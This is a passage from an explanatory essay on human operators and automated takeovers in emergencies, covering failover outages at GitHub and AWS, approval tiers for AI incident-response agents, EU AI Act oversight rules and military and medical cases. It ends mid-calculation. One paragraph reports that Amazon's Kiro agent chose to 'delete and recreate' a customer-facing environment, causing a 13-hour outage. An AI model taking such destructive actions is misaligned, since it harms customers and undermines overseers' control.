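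Designers also worry that a driver whose wheel is disconnected will be slow to take control again. Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the three groups took to press the button that ended the takeover. But the test was easy, because the car was already back in the centre of its lane and a message told the driver to take over. When the system failed to act, drivers with the disconnected wheel crashed in six cases out of eight, compared with two for the soft wheel. That difference was not statistically significant either, but with such small groups the study could easily have missed a real one. Several drivers with the disconnected wheel said they had relied on the system.

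The researchers propose a wheel that stiffens when the system's confidence is high and softens when it is low. This would help only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The original 737 MAX software relied on one sensor at a time, so it had no second reading that could lower its confidence.

### Higher stakes, professional duty and less time

The delegation games come close to the test for lost authority set out at the beginning. Participants had time to think, they faced no inquiry, and the researchers knew what participants believed about their chances. Some still paid to keep control. This is better evidence that losing authority can matter by itself than any of the accidents provide. However, the participants were deciding whether to hand over control, so their situation is closest to that of a nurse or doctor deciding whether to call an emergency team. A pilot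 has no such choice before an aircraft pulls up by itself.

It is also unclear how the control premium grows with the stakes. In Owens and colleagues' experiment, people gave up an average of $1.19 to keep control when the prize was $20, equivalent to a chance of success about six percentage points lower. If the premium stays near $1 whatever the stakes, it is trivial when lives are at risk. If operators instead accept the same drop in the chance of success, they would cause about 60 additional failures in 1,000 emergencies. The experiment used only one prize amount, so its results fit both possibilities. Few operators would knowingly accept those additional failures, but they might do so without noticing.

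Professional duty could strengthen or weaken the preference for control. Pilots and doctors have to answer for the result, which gives them a reason to keep control that a student betting on a quiz doesn't have. But duty can also require them to give up control, as when a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction to climb. Experts may have better grounds for trusting themselves, but they may also make too little use of good advice, as Logg and colleagues found.

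When an operator has only a second to act, a preference for control may matter less than what their hands are already doing. Explaining the benefits of handing over control would probably help a doctor who is reluctant to call a team more than a driver who is already gripping the wheel. The driver needs practice, or a system that works even if they keep holding the wheel.

Operators might accept a takeover more readily if they could adjust it slightly, but the adjustment has to be safe. A forecaster who may change a number by 10 percentiles can make that forecast at most 10 percentiles worse. Even a brief override of Auto-GCAS can do far more harm, so the pilot can adjust its recovery only by pulling up harder.

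## Automatic recovery and AI agents in software outages

The drivers and students in those experiments faced systems that somebody else had designed. Engineers who run a large online service, by contrast, often set up the automation that takes over from them, and they can change its settings after an outage. During the outage, though, it may act before they know anything is wrong. AI agents now extend this automation because they can investigate and fix problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Companies often require an engineer to approve an agent's fix, and waiting for approval can use up all the time the agent saved.

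### From alert to repair

When monitoring software detects that a service is failing, it alerts the on-call engineer, who is the operator in this kind of emergency. She tries to find out which part has failed and calls in colleagues who know it. In a serious outage, an incident commander joins them to set priorities and keep track of who is doing what. They start with mitigation, which means getting the service working for users again before repairing the underlying fault, for example by going back to the previous version of a program. A big outage can involve many people, and Amazon often runs three or more calls in parallel, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering.

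Companies have long automated some of these steps because people were too slow. A large service keeps several copies of each database, one of which, the primary, accepts changes that the others then copy. If the primary fails, another copy has to replace it, a step called failover. Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running, describes advertising databases whose failover took 30 to 90 minutes by hand. In 2009 Google's engineers finished a program that did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time. They showed no sign of minding the lost authority, and wrote proudly that they had automated themselves out of a job.

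Google also describes automation that destroyed data. Engineers had deliberately left the first disk unused in the machines of one storage cluster. A year later, a program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine was empty and wiped the whole cluster. Google had other copies of the data. Like the original MCAS, the program acted on a single signal that did not always mean what its designers assumed.

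### GitHub's 43-second break

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had a day-long outage in October 2018 after automatic failover worked as its engineers had configured it, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

At 22:52, maintenance work cut the connection between GitHub's network hub on the US East Coast and its main data centre there for 43 seconds. GitHub ran copies of Orchestrator, a database failover program, in several places, and the copies acted by majority. Those on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and began making West Coast databases the primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately started sending changes to the West Coast.

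The old primaries still held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so the engineers could not safely switch back.

Alerts began at 22:54. By 23:02 the first engineers to respond knew that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement, and at 23:07 they locked the tools that release new software. The incident coordinator joined at 23:11, and the team called in more database engineers at 23:13.

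The engineers applied the lock to prevent further changes while they investigated, though it may look like resistance to the automation. Orchestrator had begun the switch 15 minutes earlier, and the lock did not reverse it. Reversing it would have discarded more than 30 minutes of users' data. The engineers kept the data, although many people could not use the site while its East Coast applications had to reach databases across the country. In principle they could override the failover, but the data loss had become unacceptable before they understood what had happened.

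GitHub's engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups and then copied the newer data from the West Coast. The backups were in remote storage, and transferring and loading several terabytes took hours. The primary databases were running on the East Coast again at 11:12 the next morning, but many of the copies that users read from were still hours out of date. The engineers had also paused automatic notifications to other services, and more than five million piled up. About 200,000 of them expired before they could be sent. GitHub declared the site healthy at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

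Afterwards GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from moving a primary to another region, while still letting it move one within a region. This limit is better described as learning than as resistance in advance, such as setting TCAS to give traffic advisories only. The engineers decided on it after the emergency, when they knew what had gone wrong, and it blocked only the kind of switch their applications could not support. Engineers who objected to losing authority would probably have wanted to approve failover within a region too. GitHub was also working towards running from several data centres at once, so that the loss of one would not affect users.

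The limit has a cost, because if a whole data centre is lost, the databases now wait for a person. Suppose this takes 20 minutes, and that each needless switch between regions costs 1,451 minutes, as this one did. Then

1,451 ÷ 20 ≈ 73,

so the limit saves time unless real losses outnumber needless switches by more than about 73 to 1. The true balance probably favours it even more, because the applications coped so badly with distant databases that an automatic switch might not have restored normal service after a real loss either. Making Orchestrator wait a minute before switching coasts would probably have prevented this outage too, but not one caused by a two-minute break.

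### Engineers who switched off failover at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, overrode automatic failover during an outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to automation that kept the internet address records of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One program, running late, replaced a newer set of records with an old one. A second program then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. The automation could not repair this, and engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the records by hand.

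Later that morning, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, were checking new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment kept failing the checks and then passing them, and automatic failover took some of it out of service. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the extra connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying problem had cleared.

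The engineers were right to resist, and they stopped once they no longer had a reason to. But they didn't start until more than two and a half hours after the first warning. Like the Lion Air pilots, they faced several faults at once and had to discover that a safeguard was making matters worse.

AWS then announced a limit on how much capacity the failover could remove from one load balancer. Like Boeing's later limit on MCAS, it reduces the harm from a wrong activation. AWS also switched off the automation for DynamoDB's address records worldwide until it could fix the fault.

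### What an AI agent may do

An AI agent can read system logs, compare a fault with earlier ones and suggest a fix that nobody specified in advance. Companies can widen its permissions in steps. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes tools at Google that illustrate each step.

| Permission | What the agent does | What the engineer does | Example at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
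| Read only | Gathers information about the fault | Diagnoses and acts | AI Alert adds background to an alert, typically within about two minutes |
| Propose | Suggests a cause and what to do next | Decides and acts | Incident Hypothesis offers one likely cause and ways to check it |
| Act after approval | Prepares a fix and carries it out if approved | Approves or refuses | AI Operator, for critical operations |
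| Act and report | Carries out the fix and notifies people | Can step in | AI Operator, for minor incidents |

The last two steps differ in what happens if the engineer does nothing. An agent that needs approval waits, so the engineer can resist by not answering, just as a nurse can resist by not calling the emergency team. If the agent acts and reports, the engineer has to override it to resist.

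AI Operator cannot change Google's systems directly. It sends each request to a separate control system, which simulates the action and checks for other actions in progress. If conditions look risky, the control system requires an engineer's approval even for an action the agent could normally take alone. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's current actions, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. The King Air crew in Colorado had no such partial override of Autoland.

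### How approval uses up the time saved

Suppose a faulty new version of a program starts causing errors at three in the morning. An engineer needs 5 minutes to get to her computer and 20 minutes to find the cause. Returning to the old version, known as a rollback, takes 3 minutes. An AI agent finds the cause in 5 minutes and then pages the engineer, who needs 15 minutes to check its reasoning.

| Event | Engineer alone | Agent waits for approval | Agent acts and reports |
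|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 03:00 | 03:00 | 03:00 |
| Agent identifies the cause | – | 03:05 | 03:05 |
| Engineer reaches her computer | 03:05 | 03:10 | – |
| Engineer is satisfied about the cause | 03:25 | 03:25 | – |
| Rollback finishes | 03:28 | 03:28 | 03:08 |

The agent diagnosed the fault in 5 minutes, but the engineer then took 15 minutes to check its diagnosis, so the service recovered no sooner than if she had spent 20 minutes diagnosing the fault herself. Paging her at the first alert would bring recovery forward to 03:23. If the agent also presented its evidence clearly enough for her to check it in 3 minutes, the service would recover at 03:11.

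*AI-Assisted Incident Response* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that teams who expected AI to remove manual work now have the new job of checking its output. Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in *Ironies of Automation*, citing an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She also pointed out that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow.

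An engineer could avoid the delay by approving without checking, but then approval would be only a formality. Apart from any legal duty of human oversight, the case for requiring approval depends on how often agents make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

### Agents in real outages

Google reports that AI has shortened outages by aiding diagnosis. It found that Incident Hypothesis reduced the average time to mitigation by 10% when it compared incidents with and without the tool. Dashboards that automatically gather the relevant evidence reduced it by about 44% in the incidents they supported. Both figures are the company's own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they give no success rate. They describe one incident in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem.

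Engineers at Anthropic have had mixed results with the company's AI model, Claude. daily.dev, summarising a report in The Register, describes a talk by Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic. Claude was good at searching large numbers of logs and caught a case of fraud that people would have missed. But it repeatedly mistook correlation for cause, and once diagnosed a broken cache (a store of results kept for reuse) as a shortage of capacity. A team that trusted this diagnosis might have added servers without fixing the cache.

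The best-known case of an agent making things worse is disputed. In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineers, who did not need a second person's approval.

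Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also stresses that the event affected only a cost-tracking service for customers in one region. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, because the permissions allowed the action but the agent, according to the Financial Times, chose it. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which addresses the permissions problem and also gives people a chance to catch an agent's bad decision.

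In another Amazon incident, this one in its retail business, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki, according to Amazon. Having a person between the AI and the system did not prevent the mistake, which was closer to automation bias than to resistance. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages it was reviewing at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

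These cases help to show when approval is worth the wait. In the invented timeline, approval delays recovery by 20 minutes compared with letting the agent act. If a wrong action adds 13 hours, or 780 minutes, and the engineer catches every wrong proposal, approval saves time overall when more than

20 ÷ 780 = 2.6%

of proposals are wrong. If she catches only half, the threshold rises to 5.1%. But if a wrong action adds just 30 minutes, approval is worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of proposals are wrong, even when she catches them all. This supports Google's practice of requiring approval for critical operations and letting the agent handle minor incidents alone, provided that it can tell them apart.

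### What engineers say about letting agents act

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Grafana Labs surveyed more than 1,300 people from 76 countries who work with monitoring software. Its *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) reports the results. The company sells such software and is developing AI features for it.

Between 89% and 92% of respondents saw at least some value in AI for each of five uses, such as finding anomalies and helping to identify causes. Fewer (77%) saw at least some value in AI that acts on its own, and 15% were sceptical of it, compared with 4% to 5% for the other uses. Almost all respondents (95%) thought it important that AI show its reasoning.

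Respondents who saw no value in autonomous action most often named AI "breaking too much or not adapting" as the main obstacle to using it for critical tasks. This suggests that they worried about wrong takeovers, as the fighter pilots had, more than about losing authority. The evidence is weak because the question was about the AI's limitations, so engineers who simply wanted to keep making the decisions themselves had little chance to say so.

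At companies with 100 or fewer employees, 35% of respondents were sceptical of autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. Larger companies may have more routine faults to hand over, or more staff to recover from a mistake, but the survey does not establish why. Grafana Labs notes that models had improved considerably since it collected the answers.

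### Who handles the cases the agent cannot

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that, as AI takes over routine fixes, trying to "artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". They say engineers should instead design the limits within which agents work and check how well the agents perform. Their main reason is that Google expects AI coding tools to produce up to four times as many software changes, and engineers cannot handle the resulting faults by hand.

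Bainbridge made the classic argument against letting those skills decline. Designers who try to replace the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. These tend to be the abnormal cases, which need more skill than usual, but an operator who only watches the automation gets less practice. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and then can't easily tell whether the process or the correction is at fault. Knowledge that people rarely use also becomes harder to recall.

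She noted that many automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs manual intervention. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

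Operators may also value practice for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill, which gives operators confidence that they can take over and is part of their status at work. The case suggests that operators may resist automation partly to keep the skills they need to take over, though nothing indicates that the plant was in an emergency.

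Bainbridge's argument still applies to Google's AI Operator, which passes an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or when the situation falls outside its safe limits. Engineers therefore get the hardest cases, and they have had less practice if agents handle the routine ones. The agent also hands over a record of its investigation, which should save them time. But Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A written record may not give engineers that feel, especially if the agent was investigating the wrong cause.

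Google's earlier book agreed with Bainbridge and cited her work. It warned that operators lose their fluency and their accurate picture of the system, and it recommended regular drills. It also described how new staff had once learned about services by setting them up in new data centres, work that Google later automated.

The two positions conflict less if routine manual work is separated from diagnosing new faults. Engineers do not need to stay quick at moving databases by hand when a program does it in 30 seconds, and after enough automation the manual method may no longer exist. They still need to be able to find the cause of a fault that no one has seen before. At AWS, once DynamoDB was back, the system that manages physical servers became overloaded and could not recover by itself. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they selectively restarted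 parts of the system. GitHub's engineers had never rebuilt a whole group of databases from backup, but they knew how long it would take because they tested the restoration process at least daily. An organisation that lets agents handle routine incidents therefore has more reason to run drills on difficult ones.

### Agents that do not coordinate

Even an AI agent that diagnoses an outage well may leave much of the response work undone. The 2026 Surfing Complexity blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* argues that AI tools for outages try to find and fix the problem, but do not manage the people responding. Somebody has to keep everyone informed about which explanations the team is considering, who is testing each one, and what has changed. The author had not heard of an AI tool that did this, though a commenter from a start-up replied that his company was building one.

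The argument starts from fixation, the tendency to keep pursuing one explanation when the evidence no longer supports it, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the full pressuriser. A colleague with a different view can ask how the team knows the problem isn't something else. On this view, AI agents can be expected to fixate too, so difficult outages will always need several responders, human or AI, and someone to coordinate them. An agent can summarise the situation for a new responder, but the summary soon goes out of date. A good coordinator notices who is confused or struggling and steps in without being asked.

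Better models may fixate less, but coordination would still be necessary. In a large company, no single team knows the whole system. The team that owns an overloaded database can see that requests to it have changed, but may have to ask another team why.

Poor coordination can also produce resistance that nobody intends. A commenter on the post imagined an agent that changes a setting without telling anyone. Another responder, unaware that the change was a fix, reverses it, and the agent makes it again. The pilots at Nagoya fought their autopilot in a similar way. GitHub's lock on new releases reduced this danger among people in 2018, and Google's check for other actions in progress should reduce it among agents. Neither measure would show an engineer why an agent had made a change, which she needs to know before deciding whether to undo it.

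## Human oversight of AI and the right to override

An engineer who can undo an AI agent's change usually gets that power from her employer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee and override them. This requirement is based on the assumption that results improve when a person makes the final decision. In an emergency, that is true only if the operator is sufficiently more likely to cancel a wrong takeover than a right one.

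### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. A supplier must enable the people who oversee a system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
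- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The supplier has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It is therefore debatable whether a system may shut the operator out for a second or two. A strict reading of the right to override "in any particular situation" forbids it. But the article also says oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If an override would nearly always come too late and make the accident worse, blocking it briefly serves that purpose better than allowing it.

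Designing a system to halt "in a safe state" is also harder than adding a stop button. An aircraft cannot stop in the air. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The designer has to work out in advance what the machine should do instead, such as retreating slowly or putting the load down.

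Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the law firm Garrigues, the oversight duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in fields such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It is therefore too early to say whether the article prevents accidents.

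The article warns about people who trust a system too much, but not about people who override it when it is right. Telling operators to be more suspicious should make them cancel more of the wrong takeovers, but also more of the right ones. Understanding the system and interpreting its output correctly are more useful because they help operators distinguish right takeovers from wrong ones. The override and the stop button only carry out the operator's decision.

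*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, quotes a commentator who doubts that people always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result. Operators have also misjudged much simpler machines, such as the cooling system at Three Mile Island.

For AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 goes beyond a right to override. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each checker wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will accept a false match in

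0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

of cases, and at least one will reject a true match in

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

of cases. This is a good bargain if a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest and a short delay does little harm. It would be a poor one for a car about to hit a pedestrian, where doing nothing is the dangerous choice. The calculation also depends on the checkers being independent, and they may not be if both have seen the same confident answer from the machine. EU or national law can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

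### Does keeping hold protect oversight?

Operators' reluctance to withdraw may be useful, because a person who keeps acting is still following events and should notice a fault sooner than one who has stopped. When the car swerved for no reason in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers who could easily push against the motor crashed less often than drivers with a disconnected wheel.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes what can happen when people stop supervising an automated system. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise and can take over at any moment. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road safety regulator later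 found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make Autopilot's alerts more prominent and to suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulator opened a new investigation four months later. The recall and investigation show that a permanent right to override is of little use to someone who is not watching the road, but not whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

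People who take part in a decision may still fail to examine it critically. The US Army's Patriot missile system can identify a target and either attack it automatically or leave a person to order the attack. In 2003, during the war in Iraq, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for enemies in two incidents that killed three people. Kahn and her co-authors report that in some of that year's Patriot incidents, a person had confirmed an attack on a target the system had misidentified. Army guidance made the fully automatic mode the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. The crews had learned to react fast and trust the system, so their confirmation added very little scrutiny.

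Lack of time made this worse, but people also defer when they have plenty of time. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches. Although they did not have to decide in seconds, those who relied on the system accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters had committed theft and fraud, despite substantial evidence that the accounts were wrong.

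The argument that reluctant operators protect oversight by staying active therefore holds only if they form their own view of the situation and compare the machine's output with it. An operator who only presses a button to confirm is active in a much weaker sense.

### When people are too slow, or wrong

Others worry that operators who override out of habit will defeat protection that exists because people react too slowly. Test flights of Auto-GCAS, in which even a very brief override was dangerous, support this worry. Operators can also switch off protection out of habit before an emergency begins. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes truck drivers who switch off their automatic brakes near motorway entrances because cars joining the road trigger unnecessary braking. Some then forget to switch the brakes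 back on, which leaves the truck unprotected if traffic stops suddenly further on, even though the driver may have been right to override at the entrance.

People can also wrongly reject a machine's output for reasons other than speed. The US Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy trains its crews to make the decisions themselves and warns them that parts of the equipment may fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

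Strictly speaking, the crew did not override AEGIS, because it had not taken control from them. But they made the final decision, and they based it on a belief that the system's correct information contradicted. An extra minute might have helped them, though only if someone had used it to check the display again.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's and the Navy's policies each carry their own risks, and the evidence does not show which is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart in different wars. A fair comparison would also need to count the times when a Navy officer stopped a mistaken attack and the times when an Army battery survived because it fired without waiting.

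The case against habitual override is strongest when a reliable system has to act within a second or two. But having more time isn't enough reason to leave every decision to people. The crew at Three Mile Island had minutes, then hours, and still cut back the cooling because they misunderstood the emergency.

### Medical experts and an agent they could not overrule

In most of the earlier cases, the operator could refuse or cancel the takeover. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied what happens when experts cannot. In November 2020 they asked seven Dutch health professionals to sort patients in a simulated pandemic. Four had done this kind of work as volunteers, and three worked in a hospital. They could send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward, or home. There were too few beds, and patients grew sicker while waiting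 for a decision.

The experts first sorted 16 patients alone. They then worked with three versions of a computer agent, always in the same order.

| What the agent did | Could the expert overrule it? | How the experts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Gave advice | Yes, the expert made every decision | They felt in control and most responsible, but many changed their minds when the agent disagreed |
| Divided the patients between itself and the expert | Yes, the expert could change the division | They valued this power, but most found it hard to keep track of all the patients |
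| Decided for every patient | No | They were uncomfortable and felt least responsible |

The agent that decided alone was supposed to follow each expert's values, which the experts had recorded in a questionnaire about whether to favour patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. A patient scored 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones. The agent then added or subtracted 0.25 for each characteristic on which the expert had stated a preference. It assigned patients with 2.5 points or more to intensive care, and those with 1.5 up to 2.5 to the ward.

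Suppose an expert favoured people under 60, medical staff and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score

2 + (3 × 0.25) = 2.75,

while a 70-year-old retired teacher with severe symptoms and no children would score

3 − (3 × 0.25) = 2.25.

The agent would send the nurse to intensive care and the sicker teacher to the ward. So the experts' answers to the questionnaire could decide who got the best care, yet none of the experts felt that it gave them control. They wanted to be able to step in when they saw a particular patient.

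Six of the seven experts least liked the version in which the agent left them nothing to decide, and the seventh would accept it only with a power to overrule. One of the seven explained, "I do not feel part of a team." This may reflect a dislike of losing authority, but the experts may also have disliked some of the decisions. One understood the agent's reasoning but did not always agree with the result, and had good grounds to disagree because the scoring rule was crude. Two experts were also uncomfortable with the fast pace. To separate these causes, researchers could compare an agent whose decisions the experts had already approved with one whose decisions they had not.

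The results for the advising agent are more worrying for anyone who relies on humans to have the final say. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many experts took that as a sign to change their decision, and they deferred to the agent even though they had full authority. They believed that it represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people with no medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign care to the same patients.

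The agents offered explanations that might have corrected this, but the experts seldom read them during the task. One expert said that when the agent decided alone, reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients. A supplier could satisfy the wording of Article 14 by providing tools for interpreting the output, yet leave the overseer no time to use them.

With seven participants, the study can suggest problems but not show how common they are. Because the order was fixed, tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison, and the paper's counts of which version the experts liked best are inconsistent. Participants had no way to resist the agent that decided alone, so the experiment measured their discomfort, not what they would have done with an override. Four of the experts felt little motivation to supervise that agent, which they attributed to the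 stress of the fast pace and the difficulty of keeping track. Van der Waa and colleagues also conclude that people who do not feel responsible for an agent's behaviour will have little motivation to control it, which is plausible but is not the reason these experts gave.

### Taking the blame for the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

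Three Mile Island was one of Elish's cases, and it partly fits her argument. The operators controlled the injection pumps, so they were more than bystanders. But they did not choose the misleading light or write their own training, and nobody had passed on to them the warnings from the similar event at Davis-Besse. An account that stops at their decision to cut the flow leaves out the people who could have prevented it.

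In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) argue that if other tasks keep an operator too busy to monitor the automation, people will still hold her responsible for actions she could not have controlled.

Someone who expects this has a reason to resist a takeover. If she will have to answer for the result anyway, giving up control means giving up her means of defending herself. But the reason is weaker than it seems, because taking control can also bring blame. Let

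- m be the chance that things go badly if she takes control, and s the chance if she leaves the system alone;
- a be the chance that others blame her for her own failure, and b the chance that they blame her for the system's.

An operator who cared only about blame would take control when

m × a < s × b.

Suppose an operator expects to fail in 2% of emergencies and expects the system to fail in 1%. If others would blame her equally for either failure, leaving the system in control is both safer and less likely to get her blamed. But suppose they would blame her for 90% of the system's failures, because she didn't step in, and for only 30% of her own, because she tried. She then has a 0.6% chance of being blamed if she takes control and a 0.9% chance if she doesn't, so she will take over, even though this doubles the chance of failure. If the two blame rates were reversed, she would leave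 the system running even in some cases where she could do better.

The danger therefore comes from blaming one kind of failure more than the other, and from blaming a person who had no control. Overconfidence adds to this danger by leading people to underestimate m. Participants in the control premium experiment overrated their own chances.

Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when an automated car crashes, even if the driver misused it. The experts in the triage study felt less responsible as they lost authority. People in their position may respond to a moral crumple zone by withdrawing rather than resisting, and only later learn that others still hold them responsible.

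One remedy is to transfer responsibility along with authority. In aviation, air traffic controllers already stop being responsible when a crew follows a TCAS order, so a controller who knows this has no need to keep giving instructions in self-defence. Responsibility then has to go to somebody who could have made the system safer, such as its designer or the organisation that chose to use it, so that somebody has a reason to fix the fault.

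### Full control, automatic protection or a brief pause

Recent design proposals differ on how much control the operator should keep. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo argue that users must be able to take full control because they are responsible for what a system does. This is one of their fourteen rules for designers, "Defer to People". They add that a system should avoid steering people's judgement and help them break away from its influence when the system is wrong. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after trials by 21 practitioners, but acknowledge that the rules still need testing in practice.

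Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its pilots could switch the automation off, but they had no indication of which system was acting and no way to override it without losing the electric trim. Another of the fourteen rules, that a system should make its current mode and any change of mode clear, bears more directly on those crashes. A right to full control also does not help operators who have misunderstood the emergency. Operators at Three Mile Island had full control of the emergency cooling, which is how they were able to damage the core.

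The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides the work according to speed. Automatic protection on the machine itself handles rapid hazards, because people react too slowly to many collisions and losses of balance. People decide where the situation is ambiguous, where someone must give permission, or where the consequences are serious and there is time to think. When control passes to a person, the system should report:

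- its current state and the task in progress;
- the hazard it has detected;
- its own limitations;
- what the person can do, and how much time is left.

This would have helped several of the operators described earlier, but speed alone is a poor guide to who should decide. The original 737 MAX software acted faster than most pilots could diagnose it, and it relied on data from one faulty sensor. Automatic protection should act without permission only if its information is at least as good as the operator's, or if a mistake would do little harm.

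The survey also recommends recording every transfer of authority, including who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. This would make it harder to blame a person for something the machine did. After the Colorado landing, for example, the record could have shown what the pilots knew when they left Autoland on. Some operators may see the record as surveillance and become more afraid of making a wrong decision. It still seems worth keeping, since investigators will try to reconstruct the events anyway, and a person who had no real control gains most from an accurate account.

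*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rightly insists that the transfer of control itself should be explicit, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act. The controller in the Swiss near miss of 2011 needed to know at once that a TCAS order had taken away his authority, since a record read afterwards cannot prevent confusion during the emergency.

Herrmann proposes an option between stopping a system and leaving it alone. An operator could briefly interrupt the automation or change one of its settings for a single case, and the system would then resume automatically and signal that it had. For example, a truck driver could pause the automatic brakes at a motorway entrance without having to remember to turn them back on. Herrmann argues that people avoid an emergency stop because it is costly and restarting takes time, so they let a process they doubt keep running or find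 unofficial ways around it. This is plausible, but he does not measure how often it happens.

Herrmann's proposal to let a system resume after an interruption works when the system is usually right but unsuited to some situations, and is dangerous when the system is broken. The software on the 737 MAX in effect already resumed after each interruption. It did not give the signal Herrmann would require when it resumed, but a signal alone would not have corrected the false sensor reading.

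A better design would treat repeated overrides as evidence about the machine. Take the invented figures from the beginning, in which 2% of takeovers are wrong and the operator overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. After a single override, the chance that the takeover was wrong is

0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098) = 14%.

The system is still probably right, so resuming makes sense. Suppose it resumes for the same reason and the operator, judging afresh, overrides it again. The chance that it is wrong becomes

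(0.02 × 0.80²) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80² + 0.98 × 0.10²) = 57%,

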